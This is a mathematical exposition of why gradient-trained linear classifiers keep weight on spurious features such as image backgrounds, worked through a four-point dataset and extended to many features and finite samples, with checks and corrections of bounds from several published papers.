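The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" has error rate 1 − p, so its coefficient is w*. (Friedman and colleagues omit the factor ½ when they list the algorithm, which doubles every coefficient but changes no prediction.) They also prove that after each reweighting, the latest rule is wrong on exactly half of the data by weight. Likewise, when v = w*, the two groups carry equal weight, so their pushes on the spurious weight cancel, and the background predicts the label no better than a coin flip on the reweighted examples.

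With B = 1, each weight tends to half the log-odds of its own feature. The background is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its weight tends to the finite value w*. The shape is never wrong, so its weight grows without bound, and the ratio of the background weight to the shape weight tends to zero. If the shape were also sometimes wrong, independently of the background, its weight would tend to a finite value too, and the ratio would settle above zero.

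If AdaBoost had to choose between a shape rule and a background rule on the four-point dataset, it would pick the shape rule first. Because that rule makes no errors, AdaBoost would give it an infinite coefficient and never use the background rule. Gradient flow changes both weights at once, so the background weight ends up at its full half log-odds even though the shape alone classifies every example correctly.

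With logistic loss, unlike exponential loss, the spurious contribution levels off below the value it would reach if the background were the only feature. A classifier that sees only the background and minimises the average of ln(1 + exp(−yf)) ends at the log-odds, 2w*, or 2.20 at p = 0.9. (Friedman and colleagues put a 2 in the exponent, which gives the two losses the same minimiser.) When the invariant weight is also growing, the point where the pushes cancel moves down from 2w* towards w*, which explains the slight overshoot under logistic loss at B = 1.

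### Why training never removes the spurious weight

Nagarajan and colleagues write that later gradients take exponentially long to remove the absorbed spurious component, even if they eventually do. In the four-point dataset under exponential loss, they never remove it. If the spurious weight starts at zero, it rises throughout training. It falls only if it starts above its limit, and then only as far as that limit. The ratio goes to zero only because the invariant weight keeps growing, at a rate that has dropped to about 1/t, while the spurious weight approaches its limit.

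The product form of the loss also explains why gradient flow does not push the spurious weight back toward zero. The second factor is 2√(p(1 − p)) at v = w*, compared with 1 at v = 0. Setting the spurious weight to zero late in training would raise the loss by two thirds at p = 0.9 and multiply it by about five at p = 0.99, although the classifier would still get every training example right.

Suppose we set the spurious weight to zero at t = 10⁴, with p = 0.9 and B = 1, and then resumed training. Both margins would restart at 8.70, the current invariant weight. By the margin equations, the spurious weight would follow its original curve with time stretched by a factor of exp(8.70), or about 6,000. It reached 0.92 at t = 10 in the original run, so it would now take about 60,000 units of time to return to that value. Its limit would again be w*.

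The background also slows the growth of the invariant weight, a mild case of what neural network researchers call gradient starvation. With v at w*, the invariant weight grows at 2√(p(1 − p)) times the speed it would have at the same value with no background, which is 0.6 times at p = 0.9 and 0.2 times at p = 0.99. Because the speed also falls as the weight grows, the weight only trails its value in a run without the background by a fixed amount, about 0.51 at p = 0.9 and 1.61 at p = 0.99.

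*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a two-layer network where the invariant signal is a nonlinear combination of two inputs. Large majority margins slow the growth of the spurious feature but don't stop it. Preliminary evidence in the paper suggests that when the minority's share stays fixed as the number of inputs grows, the network eventually learns the signal but also keeps the spurious feature.

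## Why is the decay so slow, and does it hold for other data?

The weight ratio falls slowly because the spurious weight levels off while the invariant weight grows only like ln t. On any linearly separable dataset, not just the four-point one, the weights grow like ln t along the max-margin vector and at most like ln ln t in every other direction, so the ratio tends to zero whenever the max-margin vector has no spurious part. How quickly the ratio falls depends heavily on the alignment rate p.

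### Where the logarithm comes from

An example with margin m pushes the weights with strength exp(−m). Each extra unit of margin therefore weakens the push by a factor of about 2.7, and the next unit takes about 2.7 times as long. Reaching margin m takes time of order exp(m), so after time t the margin is about ln t.

When examples have different margins, only those with the smallest margin, the support vectors, move the weights in the long run. In the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t), where ŵ is the max-margin vector and ρ(t) is the remainder. If ŵ gives an example margin m ≥ 1, that example's margin during training is about m ln t, so its contribution to the gradient scales as exp(−m ln t) = t^(−m). The contribution is of order 1/t for m = 1 and of order 1/t² for m = 2, which is ten thousand times smaller at t = 10⁴. Added up over training, contributions of 1/t grow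 like ln t without limit, while contributions of 1/t² after t = 1 total less than 1.

The direction of the weights must therefore approach a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients:

ŵ = the sum of α_n y_n x_n, with α_n ≥ 0, and α_n = 0 for every example whose margin exceeds 1

These conditions identify the shortest vector with all margins at least 1, which is why the max-margin classifier appears even though it is not part of the loss. The coefficients α_n are the dual variables of the max-margin problem. This sketch assumes that the direction converges. The full proof avoids that assumption by subtracting ŵ ln t from the weights and bounding the remainder.

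### The loss falls much faster than the ratio

Along gradient flow the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖². For exponential loss, the length of the gradient lies between γL and RL, where R is the length of the longest input and γ = 1/‖ŵ‖ is the best margin that a weight vector of length 1 can achieve. If the weights start at zero, so that L(0) = 1, integrating gives

1/(1 + R²t) ≤ L(t) ≤ 1/(1 + γ²t).

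(*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* gives the bounds for inputs scaled so that R = 1.) The loss therefore falls like 1/t on every linearly separable dataset. According to Soudry and colleagues, on almost every such dataset the distance between the unit vectors along w(t) and ŵ shrinks only like 1/ln t, and one minus the cosine of the angle between them shrinks like 1/ln² t. The smallest margin, divided by the length of the weight vector, approaches its largest possible value at the rate 1/ln t. Soudry and colleagues also construct an example that attains these rates.

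The exact solution for the four points, with p = 0.9 and B = 1, gives these values:

| t | Loss | One minus the cosine | Shortfall in margin | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.0097 | 0.032 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 10⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.0079 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.0034 | 0.086 | 0.083 |

Doubling the training time halves the loss, but halving the ratio requires roughly squaring the training time. How close the weights seem to the max-margin direction also depends on the measure. At t = 10⁴, their cosine with that direction is 0.992, but the ratio is still 0.13.

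Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, with a fixed step size, an exponential tail gives the best margin convergence rate within a broad family of loss functions, and that this rate is 1/ln t. Losses with polynomial tails may not lead to the max-margin direction.

Recent work has not removed the logarithm for small fixed steps. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* proves a faster early phase of alignment, but only up to a cosine that depends on the dataset. For the four points at B = 1, that cosine is 0.71, or a ratio of 1. Training starts at a ratio of 2p − 1, which is already below 1, so it begins past the point the faster phase reaches. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, show that with a step size of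 1/ε, gradient descent reaches loss ε in a number of steps that grows only like a power of ln(1/ε), but their theorem does not cover the direction of the weights. Methods that rescale the gradient do make the direction converge faster. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) cites a margin gap of order 1/t for normalised gradient descent, against 1/ln t for ordinary gradient descent.

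### The remainder for the four points

In the four-point dataset, ŵ = (1, 0), so all of the spurious weight is in the remainder. With Theorem 4 of Soudry and colleagues, we can calculate the remainder's limit without solving for the whole course of training.

If the remainder tends to a constant vector w̃, a support vector that makes up a given share of the data pushes with strength (1/t) × share × exp(−its margin under w̃). Together these pushes must move the weights at the speed of ŵ ln t, which is ŵ/t. Comparing this with the formula for ŵ in terms of the dual variables gives, for each support vector,

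share × exp(−its margin under w̃) = α

The theorem needs every support vector to have a positive dual variable, and the support vectors to span the data. Once we merge identical terms in the loss, the four points meet both conditions. The majority has the vector y x = (1, B) and share p, and the minority has (1, −B) and share 1 − p. Since

(1, 0) = ½ (1, B) + ½ (1, −B),

both dual variables are ½, whatever the value of p. The two conditions are then

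p exp(−(w̃_inv + B w̃_sp)) = ½

(1 − p) exp(−(w̃_inv − B w̃_sp)) = ½

Taking logarithms turns them into w̃_inv + B w̃_sp = ln(2p) and w̃_inv − B w̃_sp = ln(2(1 − p)). Half the difference and half the sum give

w̃_sp = w*/B,  w̃_inv = ½ ln(4p(1 − p))

The first is the limit of the spurious weight, and the second is the constant that accompanies ln t in the invariant weight. Both agree with the exact solution at B = 1, but this calculation works for every B. The max-margin vector and the dual variables are the same for every p, so p affects only the remainder.

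For gradient flow the proof that the remainder converges is short. Let r be the difference between w(t) and ŵ ln t + w̃, and let z be the amount that r adds to a group's margin. Differentiating the squared length of r gives

d‖r‖²/dt = (1/t) × the sum over the two groups of z (exp(−z) − 1)

The factor exp(−z) − 1 has the opposite sign to z, so no term in the sum is ever positive. The distance shrinks until both values of z are zero, and then r is zero too. Examples beyond the support vectors add terms of order t^(−m) with m above 1, and the total of these terms over all of training is finite.

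*Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) describes the remainder for general data, extending the earlier finding that the background weight levels off at the value it would reach if the pictures contained no animals. The description uses the support vectors with their components along ŵ removed. For the four points, this removes the shape and leaves +B with share p and −B with share 1 − p. No weight vector separates these projected vectors, so their exponential loss is smallest at a finite weight vector, and the part of the remainder perpendicular to ŵ tends to that weight vector.

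They also show that, with a constant step size and exponential loss, the direction converges at the rate ln n / ln t, where n is the number of training examples, and they prove that neither logarithm can be improved in general. The four-point dataset gives an example of the ln n dependence. If exactly one of n examples belongs to the minority, p/(1 − p) equals n − 1, and at B = 1 the ratio of spurious to invariant weight is close to ½ ln(n − 1)/ln t at late times.

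### When the remainder keeps growing

The remainder stays bounded on almost all datasets, meaning with probability one if the inputs come from a continuous distribution. The exceptions have a support vector whose dual variable is zero. Such an example has the smallest margin, but ŵ would be the same without it. Soudry and colleagues call these datasets degenerate, and hand-made datasets with discrete features can easily be degenerate.

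Suppose, for instance, that a share q of the pictures has the matching background, with B = 1, and that the rest come from a studio with a blank background, x_sp = 0. No picture has a misleading background. The max-margin vector is still (1, 0), which gives every picture a margin of exactly 1. The studio pictures alone account for it, so the dual variable of the others is zero. Since nothing pushes the spurious weight down, it never levels off. Dividing one gradient-flow equation by the other and integrating gives the path

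w_inv = w_sp + ((1 − q)/q) (exp(w_sp) − 1)

At late times exp(w_sp) is roughly proportional to w_inv. The invariant weight grows like ln t, so the spurious weight grows like ln ln t, and their ratio tends to zero like ln ln t / ln t. With q = ½, the spurious weight rises from about 2.4 to 3.2 as the invariant weight doubles from 13 to 26, so the ratio drops from 0.19 to 0.12.

Soudry and colleagues prove that the direction converges at this rate on every linearly separable dataset. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, had independently covered the degenerate case, with a bound equal to the square root of that rate. Their analysis also covers data that no straight boundary separates, by splitting it into a part that a linear classifier can separate and a part that it cannot. The weights then follow a ray that points in the max-margin direction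 of the first part and starts at the point that minimises the loss on the second.

Their result covers a dataset in which some animals are hidden. One such dataset adds to the four points some pictures with x_inv = 0, in which the background matches the label 70% of the time. These pictures show no shape, so their contribution to the gradient of the spurious weight does not shrink as the invariant weight grows. The spurious weight tends to ½ ln(7/3)/B, or about 0.42 at B = 1, whatever the value of p among the other pictures. The invariant weight still grows like ln t, so the ratio still tends to zero.

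### The theorem for easy-to-learn tasks

A single number does not capture an animal's shape in real images, so Nagarajan and colleagues allow x_inv and w_inv to be vectors. Instead of β, they study the ratio of the background's contribution to the output to the shape's contribution. In the four-point dataset, this ratio is Bβ.

The task must satisfy all five conditions for being easy to learn, and the invariant features must also have the same empirical distribution in the training set's majority and minority groups. Pasting every animal onto both backgrounds and then duplicating all the majority pictures equally often guarantees this. The max-margin vector then has no spurious part, by the same symmetry as in the four-point dataset. If shape and background are independent within each label, the two distributions are equal in the population, but they can still differ in a finite sample. If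 the hardest cow appears only on grass, the max-margin classifier may use the background, and the ratio can settle above zero.

Under these conditions, with exponential loss, gradient flow and zero starting weights, Theorem 4 of the paper states that for every training example

Ω( ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))] / (M ln(t + 1)) ) ≤ B w_sp(t) / |w_inv(t) · x_inv| ≤ O( ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln(t + 1) )

The symbols Ω and O allow for constant factors. M is the largest margin the max-margin vector gives to any training example. The smallest margin is 1, so M measures how much easier the easiest example is than the hardest. The constant c = 2(2M − 1)/B² is large when the margins are very unequal or the spurious feature is weak, and a large c makes the lower bound small. In the four-point dataset, M = 1 and c = 2/B².

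The proof starts from the fact that the loss again splits into a shape factor and a background factor. Writing A(t) for the average of exp(−y w_inv · x_inv), the spurious weight follows

dw_sp/dt = A(t) B [p exp(−B w_sp) − (1 − p) exp(B w_sp)]

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues then shows how fast the invariant part grows. Once t is large enough that ln ln t is small next to ln t, the shape's contribution to any training example lies between ½ ln(1 + t) and 2M ln(1 + t).

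The spurious contribution never exceeds w*, so dividing w* by ½ ln(1 + t) gives the upper bound, ln[p/(1 − p)]/ln(1 + t).

For the lower bound, Nagarajan and colleagues replace A(t) with the smaller quantity (1 + t)^(−2M) and the minority's push with its largest possible value, then integrate the resulting inequality. They again need large t, so that 1 − (1 + t)^(1−2M) is at least one half. The integration also has a gap, because it starts at t = 0 but the estimate of the invariant part holds only at late times. If the invariant feature took the values ±10, for example, the shape's contribution would initially grow at a rate of 100, while the estimate allows a rate of only 2.

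We can close the gap and obtain a sharper result by using the lower bound on the loss. The background factor of the loss starts at 1 and falls, so A(t) is at least L(t), which in turn is at least 1/(1 + R²t). The integral of A(t) over all of training is therefore infinite. That is enough to carry B w_sp all the way to w*, on every dataset that the theorem covers. If m is an example's margin under the max-margin vector, then at late times

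B w_sp(t) / |w_inv(t) · x_inv| ≈ w*/(m ln t)

The hardest training examples, those with m = 1, depend most on the background. The quotient is M times smaller for the easiest examples.

For the four points with B = 1, we can compare the numbers that multiply 1/ln t, using the constant factors from the published proof:

| p | Lower bound | Exact | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
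| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 2.30 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.19 | 3.45 | 6.91 |

The upper bound is too high by a factor of 2, because the proof uses only half of the invariant part's growth. The lower bound is too low by a factor of more than 9 at p = 0.9, and it is even looser when margins are unequal. With M = 5, the lower bound is about 0.003, while the exact values for different examples range from 0.22 to 1.10. Most of this gap comes from replacing A(t) with (1 + t)^(−2M), which makes the total push on the spurious weight finite when it is actually infinite.

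When B is small, a low bound is partly justified, because the spurious contribution then approaches w* extremely slowly.

### What the alignment rate adds

The general convergence theorem gives the rate 1/ln t for every p, and Nagarajan and colleagues proved theirs to show how the constant in front of 1/ln t depends on p. Their main text describes this constant as rising from 0 at p = ½ to infinity as p approaches 1. Their upper bound and the exact constant w* do rise this way, but their lower bound does not, because its constant never exceeds ln 2 in the informal version of the theorem. That the slowdown is unlimited therefore follows from the exact constant, but not from the published bounds alone.

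A modest increase in w* greatly increases training time. The time needed to reach a ratio β contains the factor exp(w*/β), which at B = 1 equals the odds p/(1 − p) raised to the power 1/(2β). For a ratio of 0.1, this power is 5. Increasing p from 0.9 to 0.99 then raises the odds from 9 to 99, and the time from about 10⁵ to about 5 × 10¹⁰.

In a finite training set of n examples, the constant w* is at most ½ ln(n − 1) as long as the minority group contains at least one example. This bound is 3.5 for a thousand examples and 6.9 for a million. A single cow on sand among a million pictures is enough to make the ratio tend to zero, but with B = 1, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 5 × 10³² units of time.

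## What happens when there are many spurious features?

A photograph usually has more than one spurious feature. Cows may tend to appear on grass, in daylight and near fences, while camels may not. With unlimited data, the ratio of each spurious weight to the invariant weight still tends to zero, however many spurious features there are. But the time this takes grows exponentially with their number, and many spurious features with small weights can together outweigh the animal's shape. With a finite training set and enough spurious features, the ratios no longer all tend to zero.

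### One shape and D backgrounds

Park and colleagues keep the invariant feature equal to the label and add D spurious features, each equal to y with probability p and −y otherwise, independently of the others. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. The loss therefore splits into one factor per feature:

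L = exp(−w_inv) × the product over i of [p exp(−w_i) + (1 − p) exp(w_i)]

Their Proposition 1 assumes that the invariant weight starts above zero and that each spurious weight starts between zero and the half log-odds w*. Under gradient flow the invariant weight then grows without bound, every spurious weight rises to w*, and each ratio w_i/w_inv tends to zero. The proposition also bounds the invariant weight:

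ln(exp(w_inv(0)) + (4p(1 − p))^(D/2) t) ≤ w_inv(t) ≤ ln(exp(w_inv(0)) + t × the product over i of [p exp(−w_i(0)) + √(p(1 − p))])

Both bounds follow because the invariant weight grows at a rate equal to the loss. For the lower bound, Park and colleagues replace each bracket in the loss with its smallest possible value, 2√(p(1 − p)). For the upper bound, they use the majority term's starting value and the minority term's final value. These never occur together, so the upper bound is loose. With 15 spurious weights starting near zero and p = 0.9, it puts the product of the brackets at about 15, but the true product starts near 1 and only falls. If all weights start at zero, w_inv never exceeds ln(1 + t).

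### The same path at a lower speed

Each spurious weight moves at the speed

dw_i/dt = L tanh(w* − w_i),

and the invariant weight moves at speed L. Dividing one by the other removes the loss, and with it every trace of the other features:

dw_i/dw_inv = tanh(w* − w_i)

This is the equation for a single spurious feature at B = 1. Starting from zero weights, its solution is again sinh(w* − w_i) = sinh(w*) exp(−w_inv) for any D. The invariant weight therefore determines every spurious weight, regardless of how many there are.

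The number of features matters only for how long the weights take to travel along this path. Write u for exp(w_inv). Substituting the path into the loss gives

du/dt = (4p(1 − p) + (2p − 1)²/u²)^(D/2)

At D = 1 this integrates to the exact solution for the four points. For larger D, a numerical integral gives the time at which u reaches a given value. Late in training the second term is negligible, so u grows like (4p(1 − p))^(D/2) t. At p = 0.9 each extra spurious feature multiplies the growth rate by 0.6, so with 15 of them u grows about 2,100 times more slowly than with none.

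| t | w_inv, D = 15 | Each ratio, D = 1 | Each ratio, D = 15 | Sum of the 15 ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 9.8 |
| 10⁴ | 2.28 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 6.3 |
| 10⁶ | 6.17 | 0.083 | 0.18 | 2.7 |

With p = 0.9, training loss again does not show how heavily a classifier relies on spurious features. At t = 10⁴, the loss is about 0.00006 with 15 spurious features and 0.0001 with one, although the classifier with 15 relies on them far more.

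The slowdown is a form of gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains that once a network handles an example well using one feature, that example contributes little gradient for learning any other. In its illustration, a two-layer network uses both inputs to separate two classes. When the points are shifted slightly so that the data become linearly separable, the network uses only the horizontal input. In the model here, a typical picture has 13 or 14 of its 15 spurious features aligned with the label, so its margin is large before the invariant weight has grown much. The starvation is never complete, because the invariant weight keeps growing as long as there is any loss.

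Removing a spurious feature from the data therefore helps with all the others. The remaining weights follow the same path faster, so the ratios of spurious to invariant weight are smaller at any given time. However, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of research on shortcuts, cites a finding that mitigating one shortcut increases dependence on others. The model here assumes independent features, exponential loss and unlimited data, none of which need hold in practice.

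### When small weights outvote a large one

If a new picture has k more reversed spurious features than aligned ones, its margin is w_inv − k w_sp, so the classifier gets it right only when the ratio w_sp/w_inv is below 1/k. If all D spurious features are reversed, the ratio must be below 1/D.

By the time this happens for large D, the spurious weights have practically reached w*, so the condition is that w_inv exceeds D w*. At D = 15 and p = 0.9 that is 16.5, or u = 3¹⁵. Since u grows like 0.6¹⁵ t, the time needed is about 5¹⁵, or 3 × 10¹⁰. For general p and D it is about

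t ≈ (1/(2(1 − p)))^D

With 15 features this is about 28 at p = 0.6, but 3 × 10²⁵ at p = 0.99. With one feature (D = 1) and p = 0.9, the classifier labels reversed pictures correctly from the start.

Completely reversed pictures are an extreme test. Park and colleagues use a milder one, in which each spurious feature agrees with the label half the time. The number of reversed features then follows a binomial distribution, and we can work out the error at every stage of training:

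| Training time (D = 15, p = 0.9) | Largest excess k classified correctly | Error when spurious features are random |
|---|---|---|
| up to 3.6 × 10⁴ | 1 | 30% |
| from 3.6 × 10⁴ | 3 | 15% |
| from 4.9 × 10⁵ | 5 | 5.9% |
| from 4.6 × 10⁶ | 7 | 1.8% |
| from 4.2 × 10⁷ | 9 | 0.37% |
| from 3.8 × 10⁸ | 11 | 0.05% |
| from 3.4 × 10⁹ | 13 | 0.003% |
| from 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 15 | 0 |

During the first stage, when the model misclassifies 30% of these test pictures, its error on the training distribution is about three in a million. A small ratio of spurious to invariant weight is also less reassuring than it was with one background. At t = 10⁹, each of the 15 spurious weights is only about 8% of the invariant weight, but together they add up to 126% of it, so the model still misclassifies a picture in which every spurious feature is reversed.

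### How large is the ratio at a finite time?

For the case where p approaches 1 at a fixed time t, Park and colleagues back their claim that the ratios stay positive with a lower bound:

w_i(0) / ln(exp(w_inv(0)) + t exp(−the sum of the starting spurious weights))

The claim is right, but the bound is far below the true ratio. Its numerator is just the starting value of the spurious weights, so the bound is zero if they start at zero. If all 16 weights start at 0.01, the bound at t = 100 is about 0.002, while the true ratio in this limit is 1.

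The proof loses accuracy when it bounds the growth of one spurious weight from below. In that step, Park and colleagues replace the factor that each other spurious feature contributes to the loss with its minimum, 2√(p(1 − p)). As p approaches 1, this minimum goes to zero, and so does the lower bound on growth when D is 2 or more.

The exact path avoids the problem. Along it the ratio starts at 2p − 1 and falls as the invariant weight grows, and the invariant weight is at most ln(1 + t). Starting from zero weights, therefore, for every D,

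w_i(t)/w_inv(t) ≥ [w* − arsinh(sinh(w*)/(1 + t))] / ln(1 + t),

where arsinh is the inverse of sinh. As p approaches 1 at fixed t, the right-hand side approaches 1. This is what symmetry demands, since at p = 1 every spurious feature is a copy of the invariant one and gradient flow cannot tell them apart. With many features the ratio stays near its starting value for a long time. At D = 15 and p = 0.99, it begins at 0.98 and is still 0.94 at t = 130,000.

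That agrees with a simulation in the same paper. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier on one invariant and 15 spurious features for 500 passes over the data, in batches of 1,024, with p ranging from 0.6 to 0.99, and averaged the results over 15 random seeds. The ratio of the mean spurious weight to the invariant weight rose towards 1 as p approached 1. They used logistic loss, which does not split into factors, so the exact path does not apply to their runs. The symmetry argument still applies because it does not depend on the form of the loss.

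### Error bounds for pruned classifiers

Park and colleagues study these ratios because they want to prune trained models, that is, to delete some of the weights and keep the rest. In their Theorem 1, training runs until a finite time t and then stops. A random mask keeps the invariant weight with probability π_inv and the spurious weight w_i with probability π_i. Writing α_i for the ratio w_i/w_inv, they bound the error of the pruned classifier on the training distribution by

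2 exp(−2 (π_inv + (2p − 1) Σ α_i π_i)² / (1 + 4 Σ α_i²))

and on a test distribution with random spurious features by

2 exp(−2 π_inv² / (1 + 4 Σ α_i²)).

Both follow from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent bounded terms is far from its mean. Here the terms are the contributions to the output, divided by w_inv. The numerator contains the squared mean of their sum, and the denominator is the sum of their squared ranges.

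Keeping a spurious weight raises the mean in the first bound but not in the second. Choosing the mask by its training error therefore favors keeping spurious weights that are useless at test. Park and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two bounds is unavoidable and closes only as the ratios go to zero.

A gap between two upper bounds does not prove a gap between the errors, and the test bound is weak. Even when the mask always keeps the invariant weight, the bound is below 1 only if the squared ratios add up to less than 0.47, and it never falls below 0.27. The bound is also the same whether the mask keeps every spurious weight or deletes them all, although deleting them all would bring the test error to zero.

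The exact calculation confirms the gap between training and test error. At D = 15, p = 0.9 and t = 10⁶, with every weight kept, the error is about 10⁻⁸ on the training distribution and 5.9% at test. The corresponding bounds are 0.002 and 1.00, and the test bound is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Theorem 2 applies the same bound to a mixture in which a share φ of the data comes from a distribution where every spurious feature disagrees with the label. This lowers the alignment rate from p to p(1 − φ). When φ = 1 − 1/(2p), which is about 0.44 at p = 0.9, the new rate is one half and the training bound equals the test bound. The trained weights, and therefore the ratios, do not change. Only the data used to choose the mask change, which motivates the pruning method the paper proposes.

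### With a finite training set

So far, the training data have contained every combination of spurious features in exact proportion to its probability. At D = 15 and p = 0.9, a picture with all 15 features reversed has probability 10⁻¹⁵, so no real dataset would include one. One cow on sand was enough to make the ratio tend to zero when there was a single spurious feature, but with many, the limit depends on whether the spurious features alone can separate the training examples.

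To see why, let γ be the largest margin that a spurious weight vector of length 1 can guarantee on every training example, without help from the shape. Now consider a full weight vector of length 1 with invariant part cos θ and spurious part sin θ. The invariant feature adds cos θ to every margin, so the best achievable smallest margin is cos θ + γ sin θ. If γ is positive, this is largest when tan θ = γ. The max-margin classifier therefore satisfies

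‖w_sp‖ / w_inv = γ

exactly. If no spurious weight vector separates the examples, its spurious weights are all zero. Gradient flow converges in direction to this classifier, and Sagawa and colleagues note that the same is true of gradient descent on logistic loss whether or not one gives some examples extra weight. The ratio therefore tends to γ and not to zero whenever the spurious features alone fit the training set.

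Nagarajan and colleagues give a lower bound for this ratio in an appendix, as an example of what goes wrong without their condition that the spurious feature be a single two-valued number. The spurious features may have different alignment rates, but all of them must exceed ½ + c/2 for some constant c. If D is large enough compared with the number of training examples m, then with probability at least 1 − δ

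‖w_sp‖ / w_inv ≥ c√D / 2.

The inverse ratio, w_inv/‖w_sp‖, is then at most 2/(c√D), which goes to zero as D grows.

The proof gives every spurious feature the same weight, 1/√D, so that the classifier takes a vote. On each example the votes for the right label exceed the votes against by at least cD on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the difference falls short of its mean by s or more is at most exp(−s²/(2D)). Allowing for m examples and dividing by √D, we find that with probability 1 − δ every margin is at least

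c√D − √(2 ln(m/δ)).

This is at least c√D/2 when

D ≥ 8 ln(m/δ) / c².

Nagarajan and colleagues give the condition D ≥ √(2 ln(m/δ))/(2c), which is much too weak. Their deviation term has an extra √D in the denominator, and even with that term the algebra would give 2/c where they have 1/(2c).

With a thousand examples, p = 0.9, c = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, four spurious features satisfy the printed condition, so the proposition would imply a ratio of at least 0.8. But about eight of the examples will have the first two features reversed and the last two aligned, and about eight will have the opposite pattern. No spurious weights can give both patterns a positive margin, so the ratio is almost certainly zero. The corrected condition requires 144 features. With that many, the norm of the spurious weight vector is at least 4.8 times the invariant weight, and the root-mean-square spurious weight is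 at least 0.4 times the invariant weight, however long training lasts.

More data help only slowly, because the number of examples appears inside a logarithm in the corrected condition. Doubling the number of features from 144 to 288 extends the guarantee from a thousand examples to a hundred million. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) analyses a related effect, in which a strong signal and a large number of features together make data linearly separable when neither would alone.

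The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the ratio can fail to go to zero with far fewer features. At D = 15 and p = 0.9, the vote is wrong on about one example in 30,000. In a training set of a thousand examples, there is therefore about a 97% chance that the vote is right on every example, which is enough to keep the ratio from going to zero. In about 73% of such training sets, no example has more than six reversed features. In those sets, the typical spurious weight settles at 0.2 or more of the invariant weight, a level that training on unlimited data passes at t = 490,000. With 50 features, the vote is wrong on about one example in a trillion.

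If D grows while the training set stays fixed, the typical ratio approaches about 2p − 1, which is also the ratio at the start of training from zero weights. With so many features, every pair of examples overlaps to almost the same degree once we multiply each example by its label. The best separating direction then gives all examples equal weight and points along their average. The first gradient step points the same way, so the direction hardly changes during training.

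### Weak features that add up

Many spurious features can together predict the label well even when each is nearly useless alone. *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* (2012) shows that a vote can be very accurate even when most of the voters are unrelated to the label, provided that the rest tend to vote correctly and all are independent given the label. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* uses this idea to explain why small changes to an image can mislead a classifier. In its example, one feature matches the label 95% of the time, and d others are normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 3/√d in the direction of the label. The sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time, so the average acts as a single "meta-feature". If an adversary shifts each weak feature by 6/√d against the label, the sign is wrong more than 99% of the time.

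In that example, a classifier needs the weak features to get above 95% accuracy. In Nagarajan and colleagues' example, shape alone gives 100% accuracy, but the max-margin classifier still uses the spurious features because they widen the margin. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest treating the sum of the spurious features as one spurious feature that always has the same sign as the label, so that the minority group is empty.

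They also tested the idea by training a small neural network to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They added a second channel of faint pixels to the images, each matching the label with probability 0.55 in one part of the training data and 0.60 in the other. When every added pixel disagreed with the label at test, the network's accuracy fell to zero. They explain this by saying that the sum of the pixels becomes fully informative, which is slightly too strong for 784 pixels. At a rate of 0.55, the sum has the wrong sign on about one image in 400, and the corrected condition would require more than 9,000 pixels even for a thousand images. The network therefore failed completely even though the spurious pixels together did not predict the label perfectly in training.

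A learner that minimised the number of features it used, instead of the length of the weight vector, would avoid this problem. In a thousand examples at p = 0.9, no single spurious feature has any real chance of matching every label, so the shape is the only one-feature rule that fits. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) proves a related general result. A hypothesis that depends on few features carries over from training to test if the two distributions overlap enough on the features that matter and on those the hypothesis uses, even if the other features change arbitrarily. The max-margin classifier has no preference for using few features. Splitting a weight of 1 equally among 100 features that always agree gives each a weight of 0.01 and shortens the vector from 1 to 0.1 without changing the output.

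## When does the ratio settle above zero?

Small changes to the four-point dataset, or to how we train on it, keep the ratio of spurious to invariant weight from going to zero. In some cases the weights stop growing at finite values. In others the max-margin classifier has nonzero weight on the background, so longer training cannot remove it.

### No minority examples

If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the alignment rate p is 1 and the ratio stays at B. When B = 1, the two weights stay equal, as the exact solution showed, and a cow on sand has a margin of zero. For any larger B, the classifier misclassifies that cow.

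The order of the limits in t and p matters. At B = 1, the ratio tends to 0 as t goes to infinity for any fixed p below 1, but it tends to 1 as p approaches 1 at fixed t.

In a real training run, the ratio depends on how t compares with 1/(1 − p), which is roughly the time the minority margin takes to start growing. If t is the k-th power of 1/(1 − p), with k at least 1, the ratio in the exact solution approaches 1/(2k − 1) as p approaches 1. With one minority picture in a million, the ratio is 0.86 at t = 10⁶, 0.32 at t = 10¹² and 0.20 at t = 10¹⁸.

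### Noise in the shape and noise in the labels

Suppose next that the shape matches the label only at rate q, independently of the background. With B = 1 the exponential loss is

L = [q exp(−w_inv) + (1 − q) exp(w_inv)] × [p exp(−w_sp) + (1 − p) exp(w_sp)]

Each factor has its minimum at a finite weight, the half log-odds of its own feature. The ratio therefore settles at

β = ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(q/(1 − q))

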